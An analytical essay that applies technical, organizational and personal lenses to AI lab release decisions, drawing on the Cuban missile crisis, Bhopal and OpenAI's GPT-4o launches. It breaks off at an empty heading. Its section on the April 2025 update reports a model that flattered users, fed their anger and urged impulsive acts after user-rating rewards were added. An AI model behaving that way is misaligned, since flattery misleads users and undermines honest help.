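# Explaining frontier AI lab safety decisions through technical, organizational and personal lenses

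## The technical, organizational and personal lenses

Multiple-perspectives analysis is a method of explaining a decision in three ways: by the evidence and expected consequences, by the workings of the organization that made it, and by the particular people involved. Harold Linstone, a systems scientist at Portland State University in Oregon, developed it in the late 1970s for problems that mix technology with people, as decisions at AI companies do. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced a text-writing model named GPT-2 but held back the full version for about nine months, citing the danger of misuse. A technical explanation would be that OpenAI judged the risk of machine-written disinformation to be greater than the benefits of open research. An organizational explanation would be that OpenAI was following its charter, in which it had already predicted that it would publish less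 for safety reasons. A personal explanation would be that a few senior people wanted the field to learn caution before stronger models arrived. All three may be partly true, but each would suggest a different guess about what the company would do with its next model.

The technical lens explains a decision as the best choice given the evidence, goals and expected consequences, including how rivals will respond. The organizational lens explains it by routines, deadlines, budgets, the division of responsibility and bargaining between units. The personal lens explains it by the beliefs, interests, relationships and power of particular people. Linstone called the three lenses "perspectives" and abbreviated them as T, O and P.

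### Allison's three explanations of the Cuban blockade

The method grew out of an argument about the Cuban missile crisis. On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) tries to explain why the United States chose a blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that his colleagues nearly always explained such events by treating a nation as one person with one set of goals. He compared them to someone who watches a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves, and who assumes that a single player is moving the pieces according to a plan. The same moves could also come from a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who share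 control of the pieces and bargain over every turn.

The assumption Allison found everywhere is the rational-actor model. In this model, a nation has goals, a list of options and an estimate of what each option would lead to, and it picks the option with the best consequences. An analyst who uses the model works backwards from an act to the goal it served best.

The model gives the familiar account of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers, the ExCom, spent most of a week weighing six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. Diplomatic pressure would give the Soviet Union time to finish the missiles, and Castro, if approached, did not control them. An invasion would pit American troops against 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would also kill Russians, and the Air Force could not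 promise to destroy every missile. A blockade would do nothing about the missiles already on the island, but it was firm without being an attack, it would take place in waters where the US Navy was far stronger, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away.

The organizational-process model replaces the single decision-maker with a set of large organizations, each doing what it already knows how to do. Standard procedures and rehearsed plans determine most of what happens, and leaders can choose only among existing plans. Allison noted that in 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order either full mobilization of the Russian army or none, because the army had no routine for anything in between. An organization's current behavior is therefore the best predictor of what it will do next.

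Allison traced the timing of the Cuban crisis to routines of this sort. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on September 12, but such reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. This one arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles on the island. On October 4 officials approved a flight over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force then quarrelled over whose pilot should fly it. The photographs came ten days after the approval.

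The choice of a blockade had a similar history. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first favored a small, "surgical" air strike. When they asked the Air Force for a plan, its staff proposed a bombardment of as many as 500 sorties against airports and artillery as well as missile sites. The planners had dismissed the smaller strike without careful study because they considered the missiles "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days. By then the blockade was in force, and the Navy was running it by its own plan. When Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked the chief of naval operations what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral waved the manual of regulations at him. Kennedy had ordered the line of ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. But Allison calculated from the location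 of the first boarding that the ships had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out, though he admitted this part of his account was somewhat speculative.

In the governmental-politics model, which Allison's 1968 paper called "bureaucratic politics", a government's actions result from bargaining among the people at the top, who do not act as a team. They hold different jobs, worry about different things and have different amounts of power, and often none of them intended the result. Allison used the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" for the idea that much of a player's position follows from their job.

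Kennedy had assured the public in September that Cuba held no offensive Soviet missiles, and had promised to act if any appeared. Congressional elections were weeks away. His first reaction to the photographs was "He can't do that to me!", and he wanted the air strike. People close to him opposed it. McNamara first argued that the missiles made little military difference, then saw that this did not address the President's problem and fell back on the blockade. The President's brother, Robert Kennedy, opposed the strike as a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Theodore Sorensen, the President's counsel, joined them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the CIA and several senior diplomats favored the strike, but in Allison's account, who they were mattered more to the President than their arguments. Allison thought the choice of a blockade owed a good deal to luck, and that without any one of several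 such circumstances, the President might have ordered the strike.

All three accounts include the Air Force's statement that a small strike could not succeed, but its role differs. Under the rational-actor model, it is a fact for the President to weigh. Under the organizational-process model, it is the output of a planning routine, and it is false. Under the governmental-politics model, it is a means of persuasion, the strongest argument in the memorandum that Sorensen handed to Kennedy on his return from a campaign trip. The choice of model therefore affects what an analyst investigates. An analyst who stopped at the rational-actor model would have accepted the estimate and had no reason to ask where it came from.

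### Linstone's T, O and P perspectives

Linstone worked in industry from 1947 to 1970, where he watched the top executives of large corporations make decisions. His field was systems analysis, which uses mathematical models and cost-benefit calculations to find the best design or policy. In 1967 the magazine *Fortune* predicted that this kind of planning would be a recognized American trait within ten years, but by the 1980s companies were cutting their planning staffs. In *Multiple Perspectives*, Linstone (1989) traced his alternative to a graduate seminar he gave in 1977 and a National Science Foundation grant the following year. He gives Allison's 1971 book on the missile crisis and his own years in industry as its two starting points. A 1985 article with the same title goes further and credits Allison with the original idea.

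Linstone's stock example is an executive who must decide whether to enter a new line of business. His technical staff have given him a cost-benefit analysis that identifies an optimal choice. After reading it, he sounds out the department heads to learn who will support or oppose the plan. Over the weekend he discusses the idea with an old friend during a round of golf. He also draws on his own experience and intuition. He weighs all of these when he decides, without a formula for how much each should count.

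Linstone set out the differences between the perspectives in a table. Its main rows, slightly reworded, are these:

| | Technical (T) | Organizational (O) | Personal (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solving the problem, delivering a product | Action, stability, a sound process | Power, influence, prestige |
| Mode of inquiry | Data, models, analysis | Consensus and adversarial argument | Intuition, learning, experience |
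| Planning horizon | Far | Intermediate | Short, with important exceptions |
| Ethical basis | Rationality | Justice and fairness | Morality |
| Uncertainty | States it, on the one hand and on the other | Avoids it | Needs certainty |

Each lens has a different goal because it addresses different questions. An engineer looks for the best solution. In an organization, according to Linstone's summary, *The Multiple Perspective Approach*, the critical questions are whether something needs doing and who needs to do it, and the first acceptable answer is often enough. The modes of inquiry differ for the same reason. Data and models can identify the best solution, but a plan that several departments must carry out needs their agreement, or at least a dispute in which one side has prevailed. An individual relies on experience. Linstone illustrated the effect with the Bonneville Power Administration,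 an electricity agency in the Pacific Northwest, whose successive heads faced an impending power shortage. One treated it as a technical problem, the next as a political problem and the third as a business problem, and they looked for different solutions.

On the planning horizon, a computer model can run 25 years ahead as easily as one, but people discount the future, so a distant crisis looks smaller to them than it is. For ethics, Linstone gives each lens a single word, which leaves room for interpretation. Rationality can reasonably be read as judging an act by its calculated results, fairness as judging it by whether each party gets its due under common rules, and morality as judging it by a person's own sense of right and wrong. Robert Kennedy's objection to a surprise attack was moral in this sense, and it did not depend on how many missiles the bombers would hit.

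The row on uncertainty matters most for AI safety, where tests are seldom conclusive. Technical analysts can simply list their doubts in a report. Organizations tolerate doubt less easily, and Allison had already described one way they avoid it, by settling on a few standard scenarios and preparing for those. For example, the US Tactical Air Command kept training and equipping its pilots to fight enemy aircraft even when ground troops in Vietnam needed close air support. An individual under pressure may need to believe one thing or the other, and filter out evidence that does not fit.

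Each department and each influential person usually sees a decision differently, so the analyst has to choose which organizational and personal perspectives to include. Linstone compared the user of his method to a jury, which hears conflicting witnesses and reaches a verdict without a rule for weighing them. The scheme is hard to test, and he did not expect it to be scientifically validated.

### Where the two schemes differ

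Only two of Allison's three models correspond closely to one of Linstone's perspectives. The rational-actor model matches the technical perspective, and the organizational-process model matches the organizational one. The governmental-politics model is about bargaining among individuals, but Linstone's table lists compromise and bargaining under the organizational perspective. He kept the personal perspective for the way one person sees the world, meaning that person's intuition, beliefs, fear of change and wish for influence. The quarrel in the ExCom, which Allison treats as a single subject, therefore falls under two of Linstone's perspectives. The Joint Chiefs, who pressed for an operation that their staffs had long prepared, belong under the organizational perspective, and Kennedy's feeling that Khrushchev had lied to him belongs under the personal one.

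Allison's third model, bureaucratic politics, already includes much of what Linstone files under P. Allison called personality the "hard core" of bureaucratic politics and wrote that people bring baggage to their jobs, such as old commitments and debts to particular groups.

Linstone's advice on choosing personal perspectives is to look for individuals who are likely to act outside their institutional role, which suggests a workable boundary between the organizational and personal lenses. An explanation is organizational if almost anyone in the same job would have taken the same stand, and personal if the outcome depended on that person's convictions, friendships or influence over colleagues. For example, a dispute between a safety team and a product team over a launch date is normally organizational, while a founder's decision to overrule both teams out of private conviction is a case for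 the personal lens.

Allison wanted to explain past events better, whereas Linstone wanted to help people act, so his case studies propose remedies alongside their findings. He divided the management of a problem into finding possible courses of action, choosing among them and carrying out the decision. The technical perspective is strongest in the first step and weakest in the last, where success depends mainly on people.

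### The Bhopal accident through three lenses

The clearest of these studies is B. Bowonder and Linstone's 1987 analysis of the accident at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, which Linstone summarized two years later. On the night of December 2, 1984, 43 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, vaporized and spread over the city. In *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, Eckerman and Børsen report several thousand deaths and hundreds of thousands of permanent injuries.

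They used the technical lens to classify the causes. Bhopal had the features of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident": a very improbable combination of technical faults and human errors in a complex system, with severe consequences. The remedy was to separate the parts of the plant so that an accident in one would not spread to the others. Engineers usually try to make failure unlikely, but this remedy is meant to limit the damage from failures that will happen anyway.

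Linstone used the organizational lens to examine the company. Union Carbide had not shared enough information about how poisonous the gas was or how to treat people exposed to it, which he attributed to the proprietary side of the business. After the leak, the company stonewalled, which he described as a corporation's standard first reaction to a disaster. The suggested remedy was to adapt the system to the local culture, for instance by revising the instruction manuals, since a literal translation would not guarantee that workers in India did what the writers intended.

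Telling evidence for the personal lens came from a neighbouring plant, which suffered no losses because its manager, a former brigadier in the Indian army, evacuated the workers as soon as he learned of the leak. The remedy under this lens was more protection for whistleblowers and investigative reporters, who can expose bad practices before anyone dies.

The remedies follow only loosely from the findings. The brigadier's conduct supports the case for trained leaders more than the case for whistleblowers, and better manuals would not have ended the company's secrecy. Linstone offered the remedies only as examples of the actions that each lens brings to mind. The study makes it plausible that a team of engineers working alone would have proposed separating the parts of the plant without examining the manuals, the secrecy or the manager next door.

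Technical, organizational and personal causes also affect one another. A safety audit is a technical document, but whether anyone repairs the faults it lists depends on the company's financial priorities. Bowonder and Linstone included a table of attitudes to risk in the same study, with fault trees and expected-value calculations under the technical perspective. The organizational column includes avoiding blame, diffusing responsibility, protecting a product line and ignoring warnings. The personal column includes fear of particular horrors, such as cancer, as well as job loss and the good opinion of one's peers. Almost all of these entries could apply to a company about to launch an AI model.

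### How a frontier lab decides on a release

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, and staff may use a new model before the public can. Before a release, safety staff and sometimes outside experts test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also look for behaviour that the developers did not intend. The testers report their findings and advise, but the decision to release generally rests with the chief executive and a small group of senior leaders, overseen by a board of directors. The company usually publishes a system card with the model, a document that reports the tests and describes the safeguards.

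Most frontier labs also have a safety framework, a published policy that links what the company's models can do to the protections it will apply. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and has since rewritten it.

The core of such a policy is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability, the lab is meant to strengthen its protections. Anthropic calls each tier of required protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and a higher number means stricter requirements. Suppose a framework sets its threshold at the ability to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to build a biological weapon. The lab's testers measure how much the model helps with the difficult steps. If the model reaches the threshold, the lab must put a higher tier, such as ASL-3, in place before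 release. That means adding safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests, and tightening security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. If the model falls short, the existing protections are enough.

The rule as written falls entirely under the technical lens, because the test result determines what the company does. But someone has to find time and staff for the tests before the launch date, which is an organizational matter. And when a result is close to the threshold, individuals have to decide whether the model has crossed it, so the personal lens applies too.

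## What each lens predicts and how a prediction can fail

Suppose a lab's safety test results come close to a capability threshold two weeks before a planned launch. The technical lens predicts that the company will delay and run more tests. The organizational lens predicts that it will launch on schedule, and the personal lens predicts that the decision will depend on how worried the chief executive is. Only one of these outcomes will happen, so a natural question is which lens predicts best.

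That question goes beyond what Linstone claimed for his method. The method has no formula for weighting the perspectives, and he did not expect anyone to validate it scientifically. He thought an experiment could test a hypothesis within one perspective but could not show that the analyst had picked the right perspectives. He also thought it impossible to predict how an executive would combine them, since executives often cannot explain this themselves, even afterwards.

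Given his caution, these three lenses cannot be proved to be the correct ones. A more modest comparison is still possible, because anyone who adopts a perspective forms expectations that can turn out false. In one of his examples, forecasters at the Bonneville Power Administration used elaborate economic models that assumed no major social or political break would occur in 25 years. Until the late 1970s the region's utilities accepted that demand for electricity would grow by 5% a year, and planners relied on such forecasts when they decided to build five nuclear power plants. When the assumptions changed, so did the forecasts, and the construction program could not adapt without enormous losses.

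### A company misled by its perspective

A smaller case shows more exactly how a perspective produces a wrong prediction. In *Defining Perspectives*, Jenkins (2002) describes an online company that he was asked to help rescue in March 2001. It had two full-time staff and a free database of website links for one community, and it hoped to support itself through advertising. The managers saw advertisers from outside the community as purely rational buyers who would pay for any site with a large enough audience, so they worked on raising visitor numbers and neglected the look of the site. But they saw their users as loyal friends. When they added a second, paid database, they offered a free trial and trusted users not to abuse it.

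Both predictions failed. The company could not attract enough advertisers, users abused the trial on a large scale, and the second product lost money as quickly as the first. Jenkins then drew up an alternative that treated outside advertisers as people with tastes, who might care whether a site looked professional. He divided users into a devoted minority, who might donate money or services, and a majority who wanted information as cheaply as possible.

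The managers' predictions are better evidence than Jenkins's alternative, because they came first and events could contradict them. Jenkins drew up his alternative after he knew what had gone wrong, and he reports no trial of it. His case also shows the need to specify whom a prediction is about. The managers applied a rational lens to advertisers and a personal one to users, and both choices were mistaken. An observer of an AI company could make the same error by assuming that its board calculates and its founder acts on conviction when the reverse is true.

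### Objections to Allison's models

The technical lens is the easiest to protect from a failed prediction. Allison conceded this in the 1999 edition of his book, written with the historian Philip Zelikow. In a passage quoted in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, they write that "an imaginative analyst" can construct a rational account of any pattern of activity. An analyst who infers a lab's goals from its decisions can explain a release by saying the lab valued the benefits, or a decision to withhold the model by saying it valued caution, so neither decision would count against the lens.

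We can test the technical lens if we fix the lab's goals before looking at its decision. In his 1968 paper, Allison proposes that people become less likely to choose an option if its expected consequences get worse or it becomes less likely to achieve its purpose. Suppose a lab has said that it will not release models that help people make biological weapons, and new tests show that its next model does. Releasing the model now looks worse by the lab's own standard. If the lab's plans do not change at all, the technical lens has failed. Allison called it a disgrace that political science so seldom formulated and tested general propositions like this one.

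*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) is the most thorough critique of the logic of all three models. It argues that Allison made the rational-actor model too weak for a fair comparison with the other two. His rational nation seems to have one overriding goal and to choose once, without uncertainty, and the model includes almost nothing about how an opponent will respond.

A stronger version of the technical lens may also fail to predict a single outcome. Bendor and Hammond use the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer badly if neither does. Either side could win in a stable outcome, and rationality alone does not determine which will. They also describe an inspection game based on Cuba. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if American inspections are lax, and the United States wants to pay for strict inspections only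 if missiles are coming. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side does best to be unpredictable. Two labs that are each deciding whether to release first could be in a similar position. An analyst using the technical lens should then claim to predict a probability at most.

The organizational model has the opposite weakness, since it makes organizations seem more predictable than they are. Allison assumed that organizations with simple rules behave in simple ways. Bendor and Hammond use an arithmetic example to show that simple rules can produce complicated behavior. Their rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 3.7, and repeats. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293. The sequence never settles down, and few people who saw only the numbers would guess that a fixed rule with no randomness produced them.

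When an organization has many rules, knowing them all may not be enough to predict its decisions. Several precedents may apply to a case, for example, and a lawyer who knows them all may still be unable to say which one the judge will follow. Bendor and Hammond's test is therefore whether anyone could have predicted which rule would apply, since showing that a decision followed some rule is not enough. An analyst can meet this test by naming the routine in advance. Where no routine stands out, Allison predicts from current behavior, which suggests that a frontier lab will handle its next model much as it handled the previous one, though that prediction can easily be wrong.

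They object that the governmental-politics model leaves nothing out, and conclude that "a model that includes everything explains nothing". They also doubt that bargaining decided the matter in 1962. Kennedy had appointed his senior officials and could dismiss them, and they read Allison's own evidence as showing that the president made the choice himself.

The personal lens avoids some of this because it excludes quarrels between departments. But a difficulty remains, because people who disagree may have the same goals and different beliefs. Two executives may both want to avoid a disaster but disagree about whether a model could cause one. If a better test would settle the argument, the technical lens is enough to explain it. The personal lens is needed when one of them would keep the same view whatever the test showed.

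Bendor and Hammond still thought highly of Allison's method of setting rival explanations side by side, which they considered his lasting contribution. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2000) contends that the later edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. If he is right about the crisis, that does not settle how well the three lenses explain decisions at AI companies. The conceptual problems are harder to set aside, and answering them requires stating what would count against each lens.

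### Decisions without a clear moment

Another objection is that all three lenses assume there is a decision to explain. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, doubt that there always is. They quote a General Motors executive who often did not know when the company had decided something, because someone in a meeting would summarize a developing position and the others would nod. They also repeat a story about a European car company whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had, and the car resulted from thousands of small steps, such as one person making a clay model and another working out the engineering.

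Even where a decision exists, the records may misstate when and where it was made. In another of their examples, a company announces a new factory, and the minutes of a board meeting record the decision. The owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site.

Langley and colleagues accept that "decision" is often a useful construct. A partial remedy is to predict only events that leave a public trace, such as a model release, a board's announcement of a dismissal, or the replacement of an old policy with a revised one. These events have dates even when the commitment behind them does not. But the commitment can come before the public event. If the factory's owner chose the site in January and the board approved it in July, a report that arrived in April cannot have influenced her choice, although it came before the official decision. Anyone who claims that a safety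 test changed a launch plan therefore has to ask whether the plan was still open when the results came in.

### What would have changed the decision

A useful way to compare the lenses is to ask what would have had to be different for the company to decide otherwise.

| Lens | The decision should change if | The decision should stay much the same if |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Test results or rivals' capabilities change | A new executive takes over with the same evidence and goals |
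| Organizational | Deadlines, revenue or responsibilities change | New evidence arrives that no routine requires anyone to act on |
| Personal | A different person holds the post | A deadline moves but the same person decides |

Comparisons between cases are always rough, because nobody can rerun history with one factor changed. The best comparisons are those where one factor differs and most others do not, as when a company replaces its chief executive between two similar launches, or when two companies learn of the same danger in the same month. Successive heads of the Bonneville Power Administration each saw the same looming shortage as a different kind of problem, which is evidence of this sort for the personal lens. The evidence is imperfect because the shortage may have looked different by the time each new head was appointed.

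Competition could fit under more than one lens, so it needs its own rule. Calculations about rivals belong to the technical lens. Bendor and Hammond regarded other players' likely responses as an essential part of rational choice, and a lab makes this kind of calculation when it asks whether holding back a model is pointless if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. Launch calendars and sales targets belong to the organizational lens, even if the company has them because of competition.

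Suppose a lab moves a launch forward by three weeks after a rival announces a new model. Its leaders may have concluded that delay no longer protects anyone, or its sales department may need the revenue before the quarter ends. These explanations lead to different predictions if the rival's model turns out to be weak. The technical lens predicts that the lab will reconsider and perhaps return to its original date. The organizational lens predicts that it will keep the earlier date, because the sales target has not changed. The personal lens applies if the launch moved only because a founder could not bear to lose to a former colleague, and it predicts that a different founder would have waited.

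Without such a rule, supporters of a lens can make it fit any decision. A supporter of the technical lens could count "winning the race" as a goal after the company had released its model, which would make every hurried launch rational. A supporter of the organizational lens could point out that some committee approved the launch, which is true of almost anything a large company does. A supporter of the personal lens could point out that somebody signed the approval. *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* gives the general principle that a theory has empirical content only if it leads to conclusions that evidence could contradict. Evidence of the goals, the routine and the person's views therefore has to come from sources that predate the decision.

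### Right, wrong or silent

A prediction about a company's decision can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to assess separately what the company decided, when it decided and who made the decision. An analyst can apply each lens to predict each of these points from only the information available before the decision, and then mark the answer as right, wrong or indefinite. An indefinite answer counts less against a lens than a wrong one, but a lens that gives only indefinite answers is not useful for prediction.

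Suppose a lab's new model tests close to a threshold. The lab has a developer conference on June 10, and its product committee approved the last three models on schedule. Its chief executive has often said in public that she would rather be late than sorry. The technical lens predicts that the lab will delay the release until further tests settle whether the model crosses the threshold. It does not predict the new date or who will set it. The organizational lens predicts that the committee will approve a release for June 10. The personal lens predicts that the chief executive will overrule the committee and delay the release, but not for how long.

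If the committee approves the model and the lab releases it on June 10, the organizational lens correctly predicted the decision, who made it, and the date. The technical lens predicted the wrong decision and made no prediction about the other two. The personal lens was wrong about the decision and who made it, and made no prediction about the date.

More than one lens can correctly predict the same decision. Suppose test results had clearly passed the threshold and the lab had added the protections its safety framework requires. The technical lens would predict this because of the danger, and the organizational lens would predict it because the company has a rule and staff whose job is to apply it, so the case cannot distinguish between them. A more informative case would be a danger that the framework does not mention, where the evidence warrants action but no routine requires it.

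The marks ignore how confident a prediction was. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes confidence into account. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that before June 10 an analyst had worked out the chance of a release on that day under each lens. The probabilities here are invented:

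| Lens | Stated probability of release | Score if the lab releases | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Organizational | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Personal | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The technical score after a release is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The three probabilities add up to 1 only by coincidence, because they are separate forecasts of the same event. If the lab had delayed, the order would have been reversed, with the technical lens first and the organizational lens last. One event therefore shows little about which lens is better, and a reliable ranking would need an average over many decisions. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so even the winning score of 0.16 is only moderately better than that.

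The score also discourages exaggeration, as long as the forecaster does not know the result. If events of a certain kind happen six times in ten, a forecaster who always says 0.6 will average 0.24 in the long run, and one who always says 0.9 will average a worse 0.33. But someone who favors the organizational lens and had already seen the release could claim that the lens implied a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6, which would improve the score from 0.16 to 0.01 without any change in the theory or the evidence. Probabilities assigned to past decisions at AI companies would therefore look precise but provide very little evidence for or against a lens, because the outcomes are already known.

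Hindsight can also distort the plainer signs, and it may favor the technical lens. Langley and colleagues cite a warning that people interviewed after a decision tend to remember it as more logical and orderly than it was. Allison worried that documents seldom record the bargaining behind a decision and can obscure it. He cites an experienced analyst who would rather have had late, partial interviews with a few participants than all the documents. A company's official explanation of a launch is likely to describe evidence and careful weighing, whatever else influenced the decision. A stated goal, a published launch date or an executive's public remark supports a prediction better if it was on record before anyone knew the outcome.

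## Decisions to release, restrict or withdraw a model

Companies publish a lot about their launches, some of it before or on launch day. Between May 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several release decisions that are documented well enough to compare the three lenses. The comparison starts with what normally happens between the end of training and a launch.

### From a trained model to a launch

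The tests, safeguards, internal review and sign-off before a launch overlap, and testing begins before training ends. Anthropic runs automated tests on several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Its staff also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

Time constraints affect this evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the slowest biology tests, in which people worked with the model at length, took so long that they used an early snapshot. Anthropic relied on automated scores to conclude that this snapshot was about as capable as the final one.

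Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block parts of it. Someone has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. A strict setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework. Tests can measure both effects, but people have to judge how many frustrated customers one prevented attack is worth.

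For the internal review at Anthropic, specialists write up the results and collect comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on what the results mean for the company's estimate of risk. This decision has become harder as models have improved. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. The company had to rely more on trends across models, which it called noisy, and on its staff's impressions, which it called subjective.

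OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks on a new model before launch. Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions, and experienced colleagues talk to it in "vibe checks". Other tests check whether it would help someone cause serious harm. The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the model and the company studies their ratings and how they use it. At the time, tests for helping malicious users could block a launch, but OpenAI used tests for deception or invented facts mainly to track progress.

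After senior leaders sign off, the lab should publish the system card with the model, but some cards have come out late or not at all. OpenAI writes system cards for big launches, so a smaller update can reach hundreds of millions of people without one.

### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company's testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

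According to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in Maine's *Sun Journal*, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry so that the company could meet a date its leaders had set. The report cited three people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

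Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the testing team, also unnamed, said the team had rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best approach. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The two sides disagree about whether the process failed, but both describe a single rushed week, so the short timeline is fairly well established.

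The company's defender said that in April he and OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Bad results would therefore have changed which version OpenAI launched but probably wouldn't have delayed the launch.

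The plan can be justified on technical grounds, because staff expected GPT-4o to pass and had a tested substitute in case it didn't. But the plan depended on someone noticing a problem in time, which meant having long enough to study the results after the tests were finished. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which studies the scores and advises leaders on whether to make changes, that the group would have little time for this work.

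OpenAI would have launched a different version only if the tests had gone badly, and would have launched later only if its leaders had moved the date. Neither side's account suggests that they were likely to move it. Critics accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of putting commercial interests ahead of safety. Another chief executive might have waited, but there is no similar launch under someone else to compare with this one.

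An analyst who knew in April 2024 about the planned date and the staff's confidence would have made the best predictions with the organizational lens, which correctly pointed to a May release on a schedule set by leadership. The technical lens also pointed to a release but gave no definite date, and the personal lens gave no definite predictions. This comparison unfairly favors the organizational lens, because that lens relies on internal plans that became public only after the launch.

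### The flattering update of April 2025

A year later, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had sensed a problem. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer rated highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

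Adding a signal can change a model's behavior. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 4 and 9 respectively. The honest answer scores higher (7.6 to 5.4) if the main signal has 90% of the weight, but the flattering one scores higher (7 to 6) if both signals count equally. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

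The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its research on related problems was not yet part of that process. The company had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It launched the model, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

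OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. It monitored reactions for two days and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

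Although OpenAI followed its data each time, the technical lens explains only the withdrawal, which came within days of new evidence, and not the launch. OpenAI had already published its goals in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the document has an entire section against sycophancy, the technical word for this kind of flattery. A company that took this goal seriously, and whose testers were uneasy, had good reason to spend a few more days looking for the cause. The technical lens therefore predicted a short delay before the launch, which did not happen.

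The organizational lens did better on the launch, because a good A/B result was an accepted reason to proceed and testers had no formal power to stop a launch on a hunch. It was indefinite on the withdrawal, because OpenAI could restore an old version but had no known rule about when to do so. The personal lens was indefinite on both decisions. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so the public record would look the same if one executive had insisted on the launch.

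A required test for flattery might have stopped the launch, and so might a rule allowing experienced testers to delay a model on qualitative grounds. OpenAI adopted a version of each. It began adding flattery tests to the launch process and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when user ratings were good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

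All of these remedies change routines, which suggests that OpenAI also saw the failure as mainly organizational. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company has reasons to blame a process rather than a person. OpenAI's admission that testers had been uneasy is more credible, because it made the company look worse.

### ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

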